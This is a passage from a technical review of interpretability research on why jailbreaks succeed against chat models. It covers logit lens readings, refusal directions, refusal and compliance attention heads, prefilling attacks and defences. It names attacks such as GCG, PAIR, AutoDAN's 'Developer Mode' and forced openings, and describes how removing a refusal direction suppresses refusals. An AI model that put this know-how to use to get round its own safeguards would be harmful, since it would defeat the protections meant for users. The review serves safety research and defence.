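Seven models are very few for a correlation. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.97 to −0.15 for the jailbreak correlation. The interval for plain requests, −0.91 to +0.39, includes zero. Recalculating from the seven published rows gives slightly weaker correlations, about −0.80 for jailbreaks and −0.46 for plain requests.

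The models also fall into two clusters. The three Llama chat models have consistencies from 0.54 to 0.81 and jailbreak success rates below 5%. The four Vicuna and Mistral models have consistencies from 0.25 to 0.48 and success rates from 48% to 73%. The relationship disappears within the second cluster, where Vicuna-7B has the lowest consistency but jailbreaks succeed on it less often than on either Mistral model. The correlation may mostly reflect how thoroughly each developer trained its models to refuse.

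The June 2024 preprint lists the first three values in its row for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in the wrong order. The published version correctly gives an ASR of 7.3% on plain harmful requests, an ASR of 68.2% on jailbreaks, and a consistency of 0.48. The grafting results in both versions confirm the two success rates.

A later study is a counterexample to treating consistent refusal words as a sign of safety. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) applied the logit lens to a Llama model on plain harmful requests and found "cannot" in earlier layers and "I" in later ones. This pattern disappeared after fine-tuning intended to defend the model against jailbreaks. If the fine-tuning taught the model to begin its answers differently, the last prompt position would no longer need to encode a refusal word, and the model could still refuse later in the answer.

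Consistency on plain requests, where no one is attacking the model, cannot show what remains in the middle layers during a successful jailbreak.

### Logit Grafting as a causal test

If jailbreaks succeed by disturbing the middle layers, disturbing those layers directly should have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Logit Grafting, which overwrites one middle-layer vector at the last prompt position. For the success rates below, they used the average vector of five randomly chosen harmless requests as the replacement, and applied the graft to both jailbreak prompts and plain ones.

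| Model | Plain harmful request | With graft | Jailbreak | Jailbreak with graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.2% | 23.6% | 0.7% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 38.7% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 81.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.3% | 39.7% | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.4% | 78.8% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
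| Vicuna-13B | 4.6% | 72.9% | 48.2% | 84.9% |

The graft alone succeeded more often than the jailbreaks on both Vicuna models, but it almost never worked on the Llama 2 models. In Llama 2, the later layers may restore the refusal from earlier positions, which the graft doesn't change, or the model may return to a refusal once it writes its second token.

Zhou and colleagues take the results to confirm that jailbreaks work by disturbing the association between harm and refusal. The graft shows that such a disturbance can produce harmful answers, but not that real jailbreaks rely on it. Their figures suggest that jailbreaks also act in other ways. With the graft in place, the vector at that point is the same for a plain request and a jailbreak. If jailbreaks worked only by changing this vector, the success rates for plain requests and jailbreaks should be about equal, assuming that the two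 sets contain comparable requests. They are nearly equal for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, at 81.5% and 81.9%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they are 1.7% and 20.8%, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 they are 39.7% and 76.4%. In those two models, the attack text must also act at other positions or on later tokens.

The graft replaces the whole vector, so it also can't single out refusal words. A useful control, which the paper does not report, would be to graft a vector from a different harmful request. This would disturb the topic just as much but leave the tendency to refuse intact.

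### Readings from attacks that succeeded

He and colleagues tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, they used four others:

- PAIR, in which one language model rewrites the request with feedback from another
- ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside an ordinary task such as filling in a table
- CodeChameleon, which presents it as a coding problem
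- GPTFuzz, which generates variations on templates written by people

An automatic judge picked out the successful prompts, and the researchers verified them by hand.

They then applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B at the last prompt position. Harmless requests produced words such as "Sure" from about layer 18 and no refusal words at any layer, while harmful requests without a jailbreak produced refusal words throughout. The jailbreaks produced three patterns.

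| Attack in the example | Words in the middle layers | Words in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, ReNeLLM | Words from the task, "Here", "Sure" | Compliant, no refusal words |
| GCG | "Sure" and "Sorry" together | "Sure" well ahead of "Sorry" |
| PAIR | Refusal words | Refusal words |

In the PAIR example, which looks like the clearest case of survival, refusal words lead right up to the output, so the model presumably begins its answer by refusing. Among their successful jailbreaks, He and colleagues found answers that apologise and then comply, a pattern they call Refusal First. The apology in such an answer is visible without any lens.

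Only the GCG example fits the description of a refusal that the model encodes but does not output. "Sorry" was among the five highest-ranked tokens in the same layers as "Sure", and the compliant words ranked well ahead at the end. This is a single example, and He et al. say that the patterns hold for "most" or "some" prompts of a type without giving counts, so the share of successful GCG attacks with a hidden refusal word is unknown.

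The lens showed no refusal words on their harmless prompts, so "Sorry" in the GCG example is unlikely to come from a general bias of the lens. But this control is only partial, because none of the harmless prompts included a GCG suffix, which could itself have made "Sorry" appear.

The definition of success may affect the results too. He and colleagues report success rates on Llama-2-7B of 24% for GCG, 23% for AutoDAN and 36% for DeepInception. Zhou and colleagues found only 4.7% for the same three attacks combined. The two teams used different prompts and judges, and a lenient judge would count more partial refusals as successes. Manual verification reduces this risk, but how much depends on how the researchers treated borderline answers.

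### Attention heads that push towards refusal or compliance

A compliant word at the top of a lens reading could mean that the model has stopped producing a refusal signal or that something stronger outweighs it. He and colleagues looked at this by breaking the residual stream into its parts. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the stream. The researchers applied the unembedding to a single head's vector o and calculated a refusal score:

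refusal score = o · w("Sorry") − o · w("Sure")

where w is a token's row in the unembedding. These are the words for Llama-2-7B, and for Vicuna-7B they used "Unfortunately" and "Title". A positive score means that the head raises the refusal word more than the compliant one.

Only a few heads had a large effect. In Llama-2-7B, head 14 of layer 21 pushed most strongly towards refusal on harmful requests, and head 4 of layer 26 pushed most strongly towards compliance on harmless ones. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. On harmful requests, the refusal head's output decoded to "sorry" and fragments of words such as "apologise".

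They then scaled each head's activity so that 1 is the refusal head's level on a plain harmful request and the compliance head's level on a harmless request.

| Prompt | Compliance head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
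| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The results of He and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the compliance head, to differing degrees. In Llama-2-7B, DeepInception nearly silences the refusal head (the paper's text misprints the value 0.0997 as 0.9997), but GCG and PAIR leave it at full strength. In Vicuna-7B, four of the seven attacks leave it at about the same level as a plain harmful request does, and none lowers it to the level for a harmless request.

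These scores are the best evidence that part of the refusal mechanism can keep working during a successful jailbreak. They also help explain why Zhou and colleagues found that compliant words dominated the middle layers of Vicuna-7B. A head can keep pushing towards refusal while other parts of the model push harder the other way, and a lens applied to the whole residual stream shows only their combined effect.

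The two heads alone don't explain the outcomes, however. In Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR have almost identical scores on both heads, yet the lens showed a mixture of words for GCG and only refusal words for PAIR. The successful AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompts barely activated the compliance head. The score covers only what a head adds directly to the logits of two words, so it misses any effect through later layers. He and colleagues measured the heads without switching them off, so they cannot say what the heads cause.

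The probes tended to assign a higher probability of being safe to attack prompts with a larger shift in the two heads. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. The choice of target words may partly explain these correlations, because the researchers chose the two words from the directions that the probes had learned.

### Later readings that separate success from failure

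No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted decoded refusal words separately for successful and failed jailbreaks. Several report something similar.

The closest evidence comes from the prefilling study by Yang and colleagues. They used the Jacobian lens to turn a list of refusal words into directions in each layer, then measured how far the residual stream pointed along them. They rescaled the results using 500 harmless prompts and their answers, so that zero is the harmless average. By the end of the attacker's text, the refusal signal could be close to zero. As the model continued the answer, the signal recovered more strongly in attacks that failed than in those that succeeded. For this kind of attack, the result counts against the strongest version of the claim that refusal tokens survive a successful jailbreak. However, the baseline came from ordinary harmless answers rather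 than harmless requests with a similar forced opening, and the forced opening itself might shift the signal.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) sorted 720 jailbreak attempts by outcome and calculated from the logits whether compliance or refusal dominated overall. Compliance dominated in 263 of the 285 successful attempts (92.3%) and in 216 of the 435 failed ones (49.7%). In the other 22 successes, the model gave a harmful answer even though the overall signal did not favour compliance. Because the signal is a net balance, refusal tokens could also have been present in many of the 263 successes where compliance dominated. The outcome labels are somewhat uncertain, because the three automatic judges disagreed about some combinations of model and attack.

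*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared a harmless prompt, a failed attack and a successful one by tracing which internal features contributed to the next token. The harmless prompt and the failed attack looked similar in the early layers. In layers 10 to 20, the successful attack activated different features. This supports the idea that the middle layers matter for the outcome, but the graphs don't translate the features into refusal words.

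The token position at which a reading is taken may matter as much as the layer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for small sets of internal changes that account for individual successful jailbreaks. In early layers, the search mostly selected tokens within the user's request. In middle layers, it shifted towards the template tokens after the request, which include the last prompt position. A noticeable share of the selected tokens was still within the request, often at punctuation marks. Zhou et al. and He et al. took their lens readings only at the last prompt position, so they could have missed a refusal signal at a comma or full stop within the request.

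Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, studied the reverse situation, in which a model refuses while its middle layers encode dangerous content. They applied the Jacobian lens to small Qwen1.5 models at four points in each answer and took the 20 highest-ranked tokens. A judge that could not see which model or layer a token came from then labeled the token's role and its relevance to the request. In one case the model refused while "phishing" was readable in its activations. The same procedure could supply the missing count of refusal tokens in successful jailbreaks if it included a category for refusal words and a harmless control for each attack.

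## Recognising harm, deciding to refuse and showing a refusal word

A middle layer may carry a representation of the request as harmful, a disposition to refuse it, and a refusal word that a lens can decode. Some of these occur without the others in jailbreaks, in mistaken refusals and after some kinds of training. In an ordinary refusal all three usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

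Researchers test for a representation of harm by checking whether harmful requests produce different vectors from harmless ones, including harmless ones that the model refuses. They test for a disposition to refuse, which is a state that makes a refusal likely, by predicting refusals from the vector, or by changing the vector and checking whether the model still refuses.

### The refusal direction

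Most work on the disposition to refuse uses the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The method averages the residual stream at the last prompt position over a set of harmful requests, does the same for harmless requests, and subtracts:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Each layer gives a candidate direction, and researchers keep the one that suppresses refusals best.

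Vectors with two numbers can illustrate both interventions, removal and addition. If the harmful average is (1, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), their difference is r = (0, 4), which points along the second number. Removal sets a vector's component along r to zero, so a harmful request at (2, 5) moves to (2, 0). Addition adds r, so a harmless request at (3, 1) moves to (3, 5). Removal makes a model answer harmful requests with little loss of general ability, and addition makes it refuse harmless ones.

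Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction r. When a harmful request carries such a suffix, its vector at the last prompt position has only a small component along r. The harmful requests used to compute r were also the ones that the model refused, so r could reflect harm, refusal or a mixture of both. The small component therefore doesn't establish that the suffix stops the model from recognising the request as harmful.

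### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes of three chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B) to separate harm from refusal. The models answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

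They read the models at the last token of the user's request and at the last prompt position. A few template tokens lie between the two, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. At each position and layer, they averaged the vectors of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones, then scored every mistake by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

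Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average scores reversed between the two positions.

| Request | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the last prompt position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

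At the end of the request, the vectors grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last prompt position, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers. In both kinds of mistake, harm and refusal occur separately, because the model either answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed those that follow the request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This fits the idea that the disposition to refuse builds up over the template. However, the models still refused most harmful requests without these tokens, so the roles of the two positions are only partly separate. Removing the tokens also makes the prompt unfamiliar to the model, which could itself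 reduce refusals.

### Steering harm and refusal separately

The difference of means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in Llama-2 and Qwen2, so a stronger representation of harm does not always lead to refusal.

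Because both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. They added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that sees harm should now give the agreeable answer. These are the results for Qwen2:

| Request | Usual answer | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
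|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | "No" | Subtract refusal direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The results for the harmfulness direction are persuasive, because adding it pushed the model towards an agreeable word, the opposite of what a refusal signal should do. The evidence on the refusal direction is weaker. In two of the three tests the answer didn't change, as would also happen if the intervention were ineffective. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect before the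 question. In the other test, subtracting the refusal direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the direction may just promote negative wording. That would fit the researchers' view that it carries surface cues of refusal.

Harmfulness directions also seem to vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, whereas the refusal directions averaged 0.89. On harmful requests from this category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, compared with only 32% when subtracting the one for political campaigning.

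### Which jailbreaks leave the representation of harm in place

Zhao and colleagues then averaged the score measured at the end of the request across all layers and classified a request as harmful if the average was positive. They applied this test to successful jailbreaks and to plain harmful requests that the models had accepted. The table shows the share that was still classified as harmful.

| Model | GCG suffix | Persuasion | Role-play or similar template | Plain request, accepted |
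|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

Nearly all successful GCG attacks left the request on the harmful side. Persuasion, which rewrites the request with arguments for answering it, often moved it to the harmless side. Some of these rewrites may be milder than the original, in which case the classification is partly right. Plain requests that Llama-3 and Qwen2 accepted were split roughly evenly between the two sides, so the average pattern at the end of the request has many exceptions.

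The GCG figures need a control with the same suffixes attached to harmless requests, which the study does not report. A suffix comes at the end of the user's message, so the reading is taken on the suffix, and a garbled string might look harmful whatever request precedes it. The researchers also identified refusals by stock phrases, so an evasive answer without such a phrase would count as a successful jailbreak.

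Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without adding attack text to the prompt that could affect the measurements. The researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. It began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. Even at the last prompt position, the difference between these accepted harmful requests and harmless ones still worked as a refusal direction. Adding it to harmless requests caused high rates of refusal, so the model had kept a signal that could produce refusals even though it no longer refused.

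### The words behind "toxic" and "jailbreak" concepts

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts too, but that something else in the prompt overrides that recognition. They tested nine attacks on five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models and took readings at the last prompt position.

They paired harmful requests with harmless ones at random, subtracted the vectors within each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that captures most of the differences. They called this direction the toxic concept. They repeated the procedure with jailbreaks in place of the harmful requests to get a toxic concept for each attack, and got the jailbreak concept from the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. Multiplying a direction by the unembedding shows which words it makes more likely.

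The table gives some of the top words for the toxic concept. Puzzler is an attack that replaces the request with indirect clues.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | PAIR | Puzzler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "Sorry", "cannot" | "Sorry", "cannot" | "unable", "Cannot" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Illegal", "legality" | "Illegal", "unethical" | "Step", "Dr" |
| Mistral-7B | "caution", "warning" | "caution", "warning" | "implement", "pdata" |
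| Vicuna-7B | "Sorry", "Note" | "sorry", "Please" | "step", "setup" |
| Vicuna-13B | "neither", "warning" | "sorry", "unfortunately" | "step", "manipulate" |

For the jailbreak concept, several attacks gave "sure" or "yes". Others gave words related to how they disguised the request, such as "character" for role-play and "translate" for requests in Zulu.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise similar toxic concepts in plain requests and jailbreaks. The PAIR column supports this, but many other results do not. The researchers list four words for each combination of model and attack, and only 24 of the 45 lists contain a clear word of refusal, warning or wrongdoing.

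The name "toxic concept" is also too strong for some of the words. In Llama-2 they are refusal tokens rather than harm tokens. They are read from the last prompt position, where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors group by whether the model refuses, so in this model the concept may be mostly a disposition to refuse. "Illegal" in Llama-3 is better evidence that the model recognises harm, although it comes from the last layer.

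The directions also summarise groups of prompts, so they do not show that any one successful jailbreak contained a refusal word. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average, and many of the refusal words could have come from failed attempts.

Zhang and colleagues defend a model by adding the toxic direction to prompts they detect as jailbreaks and subtracting the jailbreak direction. This cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The directions clearly affect behaviour, but because the figure is for both changes together, it does not show which one mattered.

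### Restoring a refusal in a single jailbreak

An average over many prompts may miss why a particular jailbreak works. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* therefore pairs each successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, and looks for the fewest internal changes that make the model refuse again.

The candidate changes come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers label each direction by looking at the text that activates it. The search estimates which direction, at which token, would bring the jailbreak's first-token probabilities closest to those of the plain request. It then patches only that component:

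new h = h_jailbreak − (v·h_jailbreak)v + (v·h_plain)v

where v is the chosen direction, scaled to length one. The search recalculates its estimates after every patch, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight patches in an early layer were enough on average, while two earlier methods generally failed even with 20. Gemma-3-27B, a larger model than most in this literature, needed about nine patches, and these worked only from layer 36 onwards.

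One case was an AutoDAN prompt that told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 restored the refusal:

- At the template token "assistant", the patch strengthened a direction that responds after harmful requests.
- At a punctuation mark in the attacker's text, the patch weakened a direction that responds to requests for computer code.

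The jailbreak therefore left the harm-related direction weaker than in the plain request. If that label is right, the attack had already reduced part of the signal for refusal by layer 11 of 32, and later layers did not have to override a full-strength refusal. But the patch was at a template token, where the direction could reflect a disposition to refuse as easily as recognition of harm.

The labels are not always reliable. At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five patches, mostly along directions for generic or harmless text. The last patch restored the refusal, even though it strengthened a direction labelled as responding to harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misread that label.

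"Refusal" here means only that the first output token matches the one in the original refusal. That is a weak test for this kind of prompt, because in another "Developer Mode" example the model began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then complied. As a partial check, the researchers applied 20 patches to each of 50 Llama jailbreaks and scored the full answers. Fewer jailbreaks succeeded than with the earlier methods.

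The choice of source token for the patch seems to matter little. Pairing tokens in the jailbreak with randomly chosen tokens in the plain request worked about as well as pairing them in order. The researchers suggest that most tokens of a plain harmful request share the same safety-related component, so a patch from any of them helps.

### Refusing without a refusal word

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* gives an example of refusal without an early refusal word. The researchers fine-tuned models to begin every answer by working out what the user wants. The training set had 100 jailbreak prompts, each with an explanation of the hidden intent and a safe answer, and 500 harmless requests in the same format.

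In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens had shown "cannot" and "I" for harmful requests and "Here" for harmless ones. It now showed words such as "first", "the" and "to" for both, because every answer opened with an analysis. The two kinds of request still formed separate clusters in layers 9 to 14 when the researchers plotted the vectors along their main axes of variation.

The trained models were also much harder to jailbreak. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests before and after training, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

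| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| DeepInception | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
| Adaptive Attack (template and optimised suffix) | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
| Prefilling | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | not tested |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 71% → 0% | 70% → 0% | not tested |

These models refuse later in the answer, so a missing refusal word does not mean they are unsafe. However, the lens readings were taken on plain harmful requests, so they do not show what the trained Llama encodes during an attack.

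The refusal direction also became weaker. Removing it caused far fewer jailbreaks than in the ordinary model, but subtracting twice the direction still caused many. The model evidently still had some disposition to refuse at the start of the answer, even though no refusal word was among the most common readings.

Information about harm can also be present without a refusal word. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers detected harmful requests in base models whose middle layers decoded only to formatting words. Conversely, Llama-3 began its answer to the question about strangling options with "I can't", although refused harmless requests were generally represented as harmless at the end of the request.

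### From a decodable word to knowledge

If a lens shows "sorry" in a middle layer of a run that ends in a harmful answer, five premises are needed to conclude that the model has recognised the request as harmful and is overriding its refusal.

A refusal word is evidence that the model recognised harm or decided to refuse only if it comes from the model's response to the harmful request. The attack text may have produced the word instead. Putting a harmless request inside the same attack text would be a control for this, but the studies of decoded words have not reported one.

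A refusal word in the middle layers may not reflect a disposition to refuse. "Sorry" might belong to a character in a story, or to an answer that will apologise and then comply. A probe trained on actual refusals, or an intervention that changes whether the model refuses, would be better evidence of that disposition.

For a refusal word to show that a model recognised harm, the model's disposition to refuse must also come from that recognition. However, the models studied by Zhao and colleagues refused harmless requests that they represented as harmless, apparently because of words such as "strangle". A harm token such as "illegal" would be better evidence than "sorry" that the model recognised harm, though it could still come from the wording of the prompt.

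The representation of harm must also amount to knowledge. Zhao and colleagues use the word "belief" for a measure of whether a vector lies closer to one average than to another. That measure can fail on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it identified only 34.0% of unsafe inputs with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama-3. With Llama-2 it identified 72.7%, but it also misclassified most of the safe inputs. A model that knew, in the ordinary sense, which requests were harmful should do better. The measure may partly reflect how closely an input resembles the harmful requests used to build it.

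Finally, the model must have been going to refuse until something later overrode the refusal. The AutoDAN case suggests another possibility, that the attack weakens the signal early and the refusal word is a remnant of it. The word might also have no effect on the answer. To show an override, researchers would have to take a successful jailbreak with a decodable refusal word and block the later contributions that favour compliance. The claim would have direct support if the model then refused, but stopped refusing once they also deleted the component responsible for the word. The defence by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this test because it subtracts a direction that favours compliance, but it also strengthens the toxic concept.

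## How the signal changes as the answer is written

The vector at the last prompt position sets the probabilities of only the first token of the answer. Each token then becomes context for the next, so the probability of a whole answer with T tokens is a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁ … y_T | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(y_T | prompt, y₁ … y_{T−1})

A reading at the last prompt position gives direct evidence about only the first factor. By the hundredth token, the model is continuing a text that includes 99 tokens of its own answer, and if those tokens comply with the request, a refusal has become unlikely. Later positions can still draw on the prompt's vectors through attention, but a reading taken before the answer begins can't show whether they do.

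Prefilled answers show how much the text already written affects the rest of the answer. In the *J-Anchor* tests, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 313 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of them without an attack, 65.2% after a short forced opening and 90.4% after 500 forced tokens. A reading taken before the answer began would have been the same in all three conditions.

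An early reading gives some indication of how easily a request will get through. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) used a forced opening weak enough that a small model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. A probe for harm at the last prompt position predicted which requests the model would refuse, but only with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

### The first tokens after a forced opening

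Kwon then tried to reverse the attack at different points in the answer. To do this, Kwon measured how the middle-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B differ between the start of an ordinary refusal and the start of an attacked answer, averaged this difference over 260 requests, and added it to attacked runs on 100 other requests.

| Part of the answer that received the added vector | Refusals |
|---|---|
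| None | about 0% |
| First token only | 13% |
| First half | 74% |
| All of it | 78% |

A random vector of the same length produced no refusals. In Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, the first-half version restored refusal in 69% of cases. However, the answers in these experiments were very short. In a related test, Kwon examined the forced opening plus 18 generated tokens, and the first half of that stretch ended about seven tokens after the opening. The results do not show whether anything could restore refusal at the hundredth token.

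Kwon also blocked attention from the first nine generated tokens to the forced opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Almost nothing changed when Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocked attention from later tokens in the answer to the opening.

The same intervention on the base version of the model, which has no refusal training, cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. A forced opening therefore seems to work largely because language models continue whatever text comes before, whether or not they were trained to refuse. Safety training makes a smaller difference. When the intervention lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, about eight times as much of the lost probability went to refusal tokens in the chat model as in the base model.

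On this account, the fading of refusal words in the *J-Anchor* study could be a side effect of ordinary text prediction. It could also partly reflect which words are at the measured position. Kwon projected the vector at the start of the answer onto a direction for harm and got 2.80 for plain harmful requests and 0.22 under attack. When Kwon forced the answers to begin with "Here's a fun fact:", the value fell further, to −0.82.

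Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence that the refusal signal matters, because they raised it throughout the forced text and the generated answer. After 500 forced tokens, this cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 90.4% to 0.3%, compared with 80.5% when they used random directions. Directions built from the same refusal words with the logit lens instead of the Jacobian lens left the rate at 79.9%. In Gemma 4, though, random directions worked nearly as well as refusal directions. The target for Llama was also three times the level of the refusal or harm signal before the answer, whichever was higher. The test shows that a strong refusal signal can overcome the forced text, but it doesn't establish that the fading of the signal caused the compliance.

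### Refusal and compliance in the output scores

In other jailbreaks, the attacker controls only the user's side of the conversation, and the model writes every token of the answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* followed such answers token by token using the model's final logits, but did not decode words from the middle layers. Its measurements could therefore miss a refusal word that the middle layers encode but the later layers outweigh.

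At each step t, the researchers averaged the ten highest logits from a list of compliance words and subtracted the same average for a list of refusal words:

Sₜ = mean compliance logit − mean refusal logit

A negative margin means that refusal words lead. If the margins for the first three tokens are 3, 1 and −2, refusal words first lead at the third token, so the crossing time is 3.

The compliance list has 21 phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and the refusal list has 26, such as "I'm sorry". The refusal list also includes "illegal", "harmful" and "dangerous", so the margin mixes refusal tokens with harm tokens. The researchers split longer phrases into tokens and ignored their order, so the lists also contain common fragments such as digits.

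The experiment tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against GCG, DeepInception and a multi-turn attack that uses three earlier turns to make the harmful request seem normal. Each combination of model and attack had 60 harmful requests, for a total of 720 attempts, and the classifier Llama Guard judged which succeeded.

Within the first five tokens, the average margins of successful and failed attempts were more than one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d above 1.0). The two groups still overlapped considerably, and the AUROC was 0.771. The margin at the last prompt position, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.680. In one pair of attempts on Mistral with the same harmful question, refusal words first led at token 5 in the failed attack and at token 42 in the successful one.

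The improvement from 0.680 to 0.771 comes from pooling all the attempts and mostly disappears when the four models are taken separately. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success within each model. The last column uses a direction in the hidden states (the model's internal vectors) instead of the output scores.

| Model | Margin before the answer | Margin, first five tokens | Margin, whole answer | Hidden-state direction, whole answer |
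|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.852 | 0.883 | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Gemma | 0.738 | 0.683 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Mistral | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.684 | 0.905 |
| Qwen | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.551 | 0.728 |
| Average | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.826 |

On average, the first five tokens were no more informative than the position before the answer. Part of the pooled separation must therefore come from differences between the models, since some have both higher margins and more successful attacks. The whole answer is more informative, but by then the model has already written the harmful content.

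Qwen is the model where the fixed word list fails. Its margins predict success little better than guessing. Its hidden states predict success noticeably better, so they contain information that the chosen words don't capture. "Sorry" and "Sure" also line up less well with the refusal direction in Qwen than in Llama. In such cases, word lists built for a particular model recover more of the information.

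The margin should fall when the vector halfway through each network points further along the refusal direction, so the two should be negatively correlated over the first few tokens. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, and both exceptions were in Qwen. Some of those 10 correlations were very weak. They were only −0.14 and −0.17 for two of the attacks on Mistral, compared with between −0.70 and −0.79 for Llama.

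In Llama, the margin tended to change one token before the hidden-state reading did. The researchers think each chosen token feeds back into the next vector. If so, a middle-layer reading taken during the answer is partly a response to words the model has already written.

### A rule that stops answers early

The study based a simple rule on the crossing time. If refusal words have not led at any of the first five tokens, the system stops the answer and gives a standard refusal. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. Across the four models combined, the effect depended on the attack.

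| Attack | Successes without the rule | Successes with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 139 of 240 | 8 of 240 |
| GCG | 105 of 240 | 45 of 240 |
| Multi-turn | 41 of 240 | 41 of 240 |

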